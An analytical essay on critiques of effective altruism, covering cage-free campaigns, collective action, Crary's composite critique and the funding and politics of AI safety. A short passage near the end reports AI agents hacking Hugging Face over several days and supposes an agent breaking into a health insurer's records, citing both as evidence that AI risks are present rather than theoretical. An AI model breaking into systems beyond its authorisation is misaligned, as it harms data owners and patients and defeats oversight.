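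Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving from a cage to a cage-free shed improves a hen's life by 1 unit, and that life in the shed is 5 units worse than life on a traditional farm. A campaign that moves ten hens out of cages gains 10 units. If it also causes sheds to replace traditional farms for three hens, it loses 15 units, leaving hens worse off overall. In a country where nearly all hens already live in cages, that loss would be close to zero and the same campaign would do good. Effective altruists can accept all of this without changing their views, but they would have to find out which eggs people would otherwise have bought.

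Campaigns' achievements are also easy to misjudge. Animal Charity Evaluators credited one of the nine charities, Sinergia Animal, with successful cage-free commitments, but these are promises by companies, and hens gain nothing until the companies keep them. A contributor to the collection makes the opposite mistake, concluding that EA is not effective at saving animals because consumption of animal products rose while EA funders were giving more than $144 million to animal causes. But consumption might have risen faster without the money, and people who campaign against cages are trying to give hens better lives rather than reduce their number.

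### Individualism and the price of a revolution

Srinivasan thinks that effective altruists overlook social structures because their reasoning is "profoundly individualistic". Each of them asks what difference he or she can make while everyone else carries on as before. She takes an example from MacAskill, who helped an Oxford student of politics, philosophy and economics decide whether to go into electoral politics. Historically, about one in thirty politically ambitious students on that course had become an MP. Using conservative estimates of the resources that an average MP controls, MacAskill valued the student's run for Parliament at £8 million, enough to justify it over other careers. If all of that value came from the chance of winning, a seat would be worth about £240 million:

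1/30 × £240 million = £8 million

Srinivasan doubts that someone with less conventional ambitions would get the same approval. To estimate the value of a career as an anti-capitalist revolutionary, you would have to put a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world, and perhaps on unrecognisably different people. She accepts that EA's principles don't rule out supporting a revolution, and notes that Engels worked at a mill in Manchester to support Marx's writing of *Capital*. But she objects that the less certain the figures are, the less a calculation adds to common sense.

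Chappell replies that anyone who believes in becoming a revolutionary needs at least a rough estimate of the results, and that it would be indefensible to pass up saving a life for a gamble you don't even think is good on balance. This is a fair challenge to a revolutionary, but Srinivasan doesn't claim that the gamble is good. She says that everyone is guessing, and an effective altruist doesn't make a guess more accurate by writing it as a number.

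Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the institutional critique is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. Effective altruists can recommend supporting a reform if that support would help it succeed. If the reform will fail regardless, it seems unreasonable to neglect people in urgent need for its sake. Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed him, compares this to the situation of a doctor in a war, who should surely treat a wounded soldier and not just protest against the war. Berkey adds that global reforms take so long that they would mostly help people other than those who are poor now, so respect for today's poor can't require us to put reform first.

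Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, thinks that this leaves something out. He imagines two donors, each of whom can give to GiveDirectly or to a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. A gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions if both donors support it, and nobody if only one does. The number of people who escape poverty is therefore:

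| | You give to GiveDirectly | You give to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **I give to GiveDirectly** | 2 | 1 |
| **I give to the campaign** | 1 | Millions |

If we both give to GiveDirectly, each of us does the most good possible given the other's choice, because switching alone would reduce the total from two to one. Yet together we miss the chance to help millions. Dietz concludes that EA's advice to individuals is incomplete rather than wrong, and that effective altruists should also ask what they can do together.

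In this example, a donor could escape the trap by considering probabilities. If the campaign would help *M* people and the chance that you will support it is *p*, then I change the expected total by *pM* − 1 if I give to the campaign instead of GiveDirectly. If *M* is one million, I should join if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that you will. But a real campaign may need thousands of supporters, and the chance that one more donor will make it succeed may be far too small to justify joining. Thinking at the margin makes this worse, because the first supporters may achieve nothing until enough others join.

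Effective altruists have ways to coordinate, and Chappell expects they would use them if someone showed them a good enough opportunity. Dietz doesn't claim that they have missed one. He mentions that members of Giving What We Can had given about $25 million when he wrote, and that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election despite outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million. But he worries that effective altruists will keep avoiding politics as they grow, because they look for neglected causes and political campaigns attract a lot of attention. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replied that Dietz's reading is not a plausible interpretation of what the critics meant. Even if Berkey is right, the coordination problem is real for a movement that mostly advises donors one at a time.

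### Crary's composite critique

Sebo and Singer treat the institutional critique as advice on how to do EA better. Crary thinks the fault is too deep to fix that way. Her composite critique extends her view that nobody can recognise values from a detached standpoint, arguing that people can't understand social practices without making moral judgements about them. Evaluators who set their moral responses aside therefore can't describe a society accurately, let alone say whether a movement has improved it. Movements also try to change the standards people live by, and Crary says the effects of such efforts are political and unpredictable, and don't simply follow causal laws. On her account, EA organisations concentrate on simple welfare gains because their method looks plausible only there, and a new metric would have the same fault.

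Perhaps only people with a sense of what humiliation is can see what was wrong with segregated buses. They can still ask whether a boycott helped to end the segregation or whether a court would have ended it anyway. Crary relies on causal judgements like these herself. She considers whether welfare reforms will make factory farming end sooner or last longer, and she advises people who want to end it to support efforts informed by an understanding of the economic and political forces behind it. That advice is good only if such efforts work better than others. Her critique gives evaluators a strong reason to involve people who understand an injustice, but movements still need to ask whether their campaigns are working.

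Crary argues that EA is popular because it fits the economic system that causes much of the suffering it aims to relieve, and she calls this "moral corruption". The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who uses it for a distortion in how people think and talk that stops them from seeing a problem properly. People can fall into it in good faith, especially when a problem is urgent, they take part in the institutions that cause it, and an honest response would require large sacrifices. So Crary isn't accusing effective altruists of insincerity. Her evidence includes their encouragement of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate more, and Singer's praise of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as history's greatest effective altruists.

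Crary draws on theorists of care and social reproduction to support this charge. Social reproduction is the work of raising, feeding and looking after people, without which nobody could earn a salary. For example, a consultant might work seventy hours a week and give away a fifth of what she earns. She can do this because a badly paid nanny looks after her children, while the nanny's own mother looks after the nanny's children for nothing. An evaluator would record the consultant's gift and the lives it saved but not what the nanny and her mother contributed, so the consultant would appear simply as a benefactor. Crary thinks effective altruists tell this kind of story about the global rich and poor, and never ask how their donors came to have money to spare.

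The example shows that a donor may owe something to people who don't appear in the calculation. It is much harder to show that the wealth of the global North as a whole depends on such work, and Crary cites other writers for that claim instead of defending it herself. Even if that claim is true, the consultant still has to decide what to do with her money. She could pay the nanny properly and then buy bed nets with the rest.

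The collection's editors write that EA supports some of the structures that cause suffering and so undermines its efforts to do the most good. Chappell answers this charge of complicity by arguing that a structure can cause some suffering and still be better than the alternatives, as he thinks democracy is. Moral corruption might explain why effective altruists had overlooked a better system, but someone would still have to show that there is one.

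### Local knowledge, mutual aid and long odds

Pettigrew looks for a middle position in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. He agrees that effective altruists put much more effort into maximising QALYs than into asking people what they want, although he notes that GiveWell long championed GiveDirectly, whose recipients decide how to spend the cash. He also accepts that people in a community often know things that funders don't about what will work there. But he rejects the stronger suggestion that this knowledge reduces the need for evidence of effectiveness. Societies are so complicated that even the people they harm can't easily see what causes what. Sanders can tell a funder why a supermarket campaign will fail in her area, but she may not know how many of the people she meets would have changed their diets anyway. A funder could ask her what to measure before collecting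 evidence of effectiveness.

Listening to people has another limit in animal advocacy. Pettigrew mentions workers in Brazil's factory farming industry who got frostbite on the job and couldn't get proper treatment. They have good reason to want safer work, but unlike most animal advocates, they may not want the industry to disappear.

In *Solidarity Over Charity*, Pearlman recommends mutual aid instead of charity from distant funders. In mutual aid, members of a community, usually neighbours, give one another goods, money and support. The Black Panther Party practised it, and many new groups formed during the Covid pandemic. Pearlman objects that EA-style charity is top-down and one-way, whereas people in a mutual aid network can both give and receive. They also create what she calls "relationship goods", such as solidarity and care, which are valuable in themselves and not just for their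 effects.

In Pearlman's main example, you meet John, a homeless man, on a freezing day. You could spend $8 on a hot drink and a sandwich for him, or send the money abroad to deworm nine children. Pearlman's view allows you to help John. But she admits that solidarity and community-building often fail to bring about broad institutional change. John is outside because the emergency shelter closes at 7:30 in the morning, and his neighbours could buy him lunch for years without changing the shelter's hours. Mutual aid is therefore a better answer to the paternalism of charity than to the institutional critique.

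Effective altruists often say that they are in no position to change the social system. Pettigrew replies that, by their own reasoning, they don't have to be sure of success. If a donation raises the chance of a change that would benefit a billion people by one in a million, its expected benefit is the same as that of helping a thousand people. Effective altruists accept this kind of reasoning about the far future, so they can't dismiss radical politics merely because it is unlikely to succeed. They could object that revolutions sometimes go terribly wrong, but Pettigrew points out that a very long future might be terrible too.

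Berkey largely agrees, even though he rejects the institutional critique. He says that effective altruists should be open to reforms with a small chance of a very large benefit. He also asks why critics who think spending on existential risk is misguided should favour their own long shots. *Charity vs. Revolution (2019)* reports that effective altruists also object that the socialist critique of capitalism is unhelpfully vague. This objection is more serious than the one about long odds, because a plan's chances can't be estimated until someone has described it.

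Pettigrew suggests looking to liberation movements for details of other ways to organise society. Many people in these movements have thought hard about the alternatives, and some have built communes and off-grid communities to try them out. Pettigrew thinks effective altruists should study these experiments, although they provide only limited evidence of how a whole society would work because they take place inside the existing system. In his view, reformers and revolutionaries can both be judging the odds rationally, given the evidence they now have, and more evidence might bring them closer together.

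## What the critique says about AI safety funded by effective altruists

Effective altruists accept their longest odds when they spend money on existential risk. Srinivasan objected to the arithmetic behind those bets in 2015. She starts from Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future people and supposes that it has only a 1% chance of being right. She then imagines someone who can cut the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is still enormous:

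10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

Srinivasan puts this at a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people alive now. Her own inputs give a ratio of 10³⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10²¹, so her figure is ten billion times too small. The advice stays the same despite the error, which is a reason to distrust the method, because if an error that large doesn't matter, almost any project with an imaginable effect on extinction will rank above buying bed nets. Srinivasan worried that people would use such calculations to tell themselves what they wanted to hear. The conference at Google fits that worry, because people there who worked with computers concluded that the world needed to spend more on computers.

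### Counting only people alive now

An effective altruist can defend AI safety without counting anyone who has yet to be born. About 8 billion people are alive today. A project that cut the risk of everyone's death by one in a million would save

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives

A malaria charity that saves a life for every £4,000 would need £32 million to do as much good as the safety project, so the safety project would be the better buy if it cost less than that. Brennan says in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon. Hardly any of them have changed how they live because of a one-in-a-billion chance.

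The dispute then depends on whether anyone can achieve such a reduction, or know that they have. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction. If that were right, the project would have to remove only one part in 50,000 of the danger. But Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point out that these figures are personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the frequencies observed in repeated coin tosses. A safety project could also backfire, for instance by making AI products easier to sell and so speeding up the race to build stronger ones. If it raised the risk by one in a million, the expected death toll would rise by 8,000.

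Matthew Halteman's chapter in the 2023 collection (chapter 6) is mainly about long shots in animal advocacy, but he also discusses the cost of AI safety. He thinks a reasonable person could find it too expensive to spend millions on "possibly foiling a misaligned AI in fifty years". He adds that the same person might still think it wise to spend something on preventing vast future suffering, and that future disadvantaged communities have interests too. Effective altruists can accept all this and still debate how much to spend. The fifty-year timeline also now looks long. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that many experts think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, in which case most of the people at risk are already alive.

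The collection's editors are less accommodating. In their coda, "Effective Altruism and Future Humans", they criticise longtermism, including its treatment of animals. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, quotes their complaint that longtermists "adopt substantial utilitarian commitments" and replies that philosophers have also derived longtermism from egalitarian theories and from theories that rank outcomes by average well-being. He counts the editors and Crary among critics who reject longtermism on moral grounds without looking closely at the facts.

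Wilkinson asks such critics to compare two futures. In one, people alive now have great lives and a far larger later population has lives that are merely okay. In the other, people alive now have okay lives and the later population has great ones. The second future can have more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality, so anyone who denies that it is better has to accept that a future can have all three advantages and still not be better.

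Crary would reject the comparison. In her 2023 article she says that population ethicists, who study how to value outcomes with different people in them, create their own puzzles by judging from a detached standpoint. That answer is consistent with her philosophical critique, and it justifies setting aside the 10⁵² future people but not the 8,000 expected lives. Foot accepted that a benevolent person can say it is better if a famine ends, and the same person would surely want a smaller chance that everyone dies.

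### From bad arithmetic to moral cover

Crary's main practical example in her 2023 article is climate change. She objects that longtermists treat a disaster as relatively minor if some people would survive it, and cites MacAskill's guess that humans would survive fifteen degrees of warming. Ord ranks environmental damage below AI because the damage would probably cause extinction only indirectly, by making politics unstable. Crary asks why an indirect route should matter less. She suspects rogue AI ranks higher because it looks like a problem longtermists have the tools to solve.

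Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar route, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat. Brennan replies that longtermists have more reason than most people to worry about the climate. Ord estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction, which by the calculation above means 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. Brennan thinks a longtermist who took only this risk seriously would consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats are larger, which is a disagreement about facts.

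In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (December 2022), Gebru accused EA of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a summary of their 2024 paper, argue that talk of catastrophe "sells too well" and makes algorithmic bias or loss of privacy look trivial. They want attention "not just on AI safety but on AI justice", which leaves room for safety work. AI justice here means fairer algorithms, less concentrated corporate power, and solutions from the communities that AI harms.

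At the Oxford Union in March, Crary (2026) argued that longtermism lets AI companies present building AGI as a philanthropic project so noble that it excuses biased algorithms, the exploitation of workers in the global South and data centres' use of water and energy. She thinks longtermism serves both "doomers", who fear that AGI could kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. In an April lecture for an event in Delft, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she developed the argument and added that AI safety addresses only a "theoretical rogue AGI" and excludes AI ethics. Much of her argument is about where money goes, what AI systems do and who benefits, so evidence can count for or against it.

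### Does safety work crowd out present harms?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports total giving of just over $1 billion for 2025, so about a third went to AI.

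Coefficient Giving's spending on global poverty has grown as well, and longtermists have not diverted it from malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced a total of $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommended programmes over three years, with $1 billion of it in 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest single grant to date, $276 million with GiveWell as co-funder, is for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

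They may still have slowed it down. The chief executive concedes in the letter that Coefficient Giving faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes needs that far exceed the money it expects to raise. At MacAskill's old price of $3,400 per life, $1 billion would save about 294,000 people, though the price would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. To do as much for people alive now, a year of AI safety grants would have to cut the risk of everyone dying by about one in 27,000.

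Crary and Jecker are also concerned about AI ethics rather than malaria. They say that safety displaces work on bias, privacy and labour conditions, and a donor could triple its spending on bed nets without funding any of that work. These grant totals are evidence against the idea that longtermists have abandoned the global poor, but they don't show whether safety displaces AI ethics.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three preregistered online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

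People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't rate it as less capable of immediate harm, and in the first experiment they rated it 0.18 points more capable. The second experiment gives the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this just missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). This effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Across the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

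The experiments suggest that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. They don't measure the effect of years of such headlines, or the effect on people who write laws and award grants. If safety crowds out other concerns, it probably does so in offices like that of the US senator Martin Heinrich. Müller and Spielkamp describe how an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a policy adviser with him in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

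### Is the danger only theoretical?

In her April lecture, Crary doubts that AI companies are close to AGI. Large language models (LLMs) would have to improve themselves to set off explosive progress, and she thinks this would require agency. She defines agency as the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it. She sees no clear reason to expect agency of LLMs, and calls the belief that it will simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

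Crary may be right that no language model reflects in this way, but a system can do a lot of engineering or damage without such reflection. A letter from Coefficient Giving's chief executive includes a chart by METR, a group that tests AI models, showing the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. That length rose from seconds for the models of 2020 to hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to the letter, Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also helped build another AI product. Success half the time is far from reliable, and software is only one kind of work, but an agent that helps build AI products is already doing some of what Crary thought would require agency.

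Agents have also done things that nobody wanted. Over several days, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, helped to investigate the hack independently. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for the laboratory over two years, so EA money is paying people who investigate real incidents.

Suppose an AI agent broke into a public health insurer's records. Crary lists lack of data privacy under AI ethics and rogue machines under AI safety, and this breach would fall under both. A safety researcher would ask why the agent broke in, and a privacy campaigner would ask what it could see and how soon the company told the patients, but each would need the other's help to answer properly.

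This evidence shows that safety researchers have present failures to study and that Crary's description of their subject is out of date, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

### Whose interests does longtermism serve?

Crary's strongest evidence that longtermism serves AI companies is about money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Elon Musk, who has called MacAskill's longtermist book "a close match for my philosophy", gave the institute $14 million.

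The ties have grown since. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, are heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes the next wave of safety money as dependent on two stock market listings. The ties also extend to bed nets, because Coefficient Giving has promised the Against Malaria Foundation future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments.

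People also move between EA-funded safety work and AI companies. Coefficient Giving was an early funder of MATS, a training programme whose graduates make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. These graduates may restrain their employers or mostly make them look responsible. Either way, a funder with this much at stake has an incentive to prefer research that companies will accept over a ban on their products.

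Yet some of the people in Crary's account want to stop the companies. She describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blogs helped shape the movement, as urging the United States to halt AI research and bomb rogue data centres if necessary. Tallinn's priorities as a donor include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. People who want to shut a company down give it little moral cover. But Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company in the same year, so a public call for caution doesn't prove much about a donor.

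Brennan points out that Émile Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is closer to Yudkowsky on that policy than either is to the AI companies. In her March talk, Crary said that technology companies were backing away from their safety initiatives, which she doesn't regard as progress. But if safety had been only useful publicity, the companies would have had little reason to drop it.

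Crary also thinks longtermism's origins show whose interests it serves. In 2023 she called it an outgrowth of EA, but by April 2026 she was arguing that longtermism came first. She traces it to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped technology would let people overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence. Bostrom was on one of their email lists, and in 2003 he argued that reducing threats to space colonisation should be humanity's top priority. Ord was working with him by 2006, three years before Giving What We Can began. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" only in 2017.

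Gleiberman (2023), in the working paper *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better*, calls EA a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She quotes a 2002 appeal in which Yudkowsky's institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. She also cites a strategy paper from the same year in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to stress safety and fairness to win public support.

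Brennan's objection is aimed at Torres and Gebru, who group transhumanism, EA, longtermism and four other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, but it applies here too. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to upload their minds or settle the galaxy, though Brennan grants that people in these movements share many assumptions and that outsiders need to know this. Crary's dates show that the central longtermist argument is older than EA, but not that Ord and MacAskill set up a poverty charity to promote it. Who first thought of the calculation about the 8 billion people now alive also has no bearing on whether it is sound.

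### A middle position and Crary's remedies

Müller and Spielkamp write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems on people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously and say that safety research and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. In their view, this stops being possible when longtermists multiply a small probability by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no present harm can outweigh the result. They would use forecasts and numerical methods, but within limits set by people's rights. They recommend assessing an AI system's effects on fundamental rights and involving the people it affects.

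This position keeps the most convincing part of Srinivasan's objection without dismissing the danger. It gives no guidance on how to divide a budget between an AI system that discriminates against job applicants today and one that might kill people in ten years. But a regulator could require a company to report promptly when one of its AI agents breaks into someone else's system, which would help with both kinds of harm.

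Müller and Spielkamp also claim that longtermists focus on risks that don't threaten companies' profits. This is plausible for research on how to control a superintelligence, but wrong for a moratorium, which would threaten profits more than any audit for bias.

Crary herself proposes broader remedies. She wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect universities, especially the humanities and social sciences, as places where people study society by historical and cultural methods. The first remedy addresses a real problem, and voters had no say in two funding decisions that illustrate it. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help a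 mathematician start an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

But a strict rule would also stop a foundation from paying reporters to investigate the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. Crary admits that keeping private money out would be difficult when wealth is so unequal. Her second remedy, protecting universities from budget cuts, depends on the first because it won't keep longtermist donors out of universities. Bostrom's institute was at Oxford, and Tallinn's centre is at Cambridge. A department that has lost its public funding will find it harder to refuse these donors' money, though.
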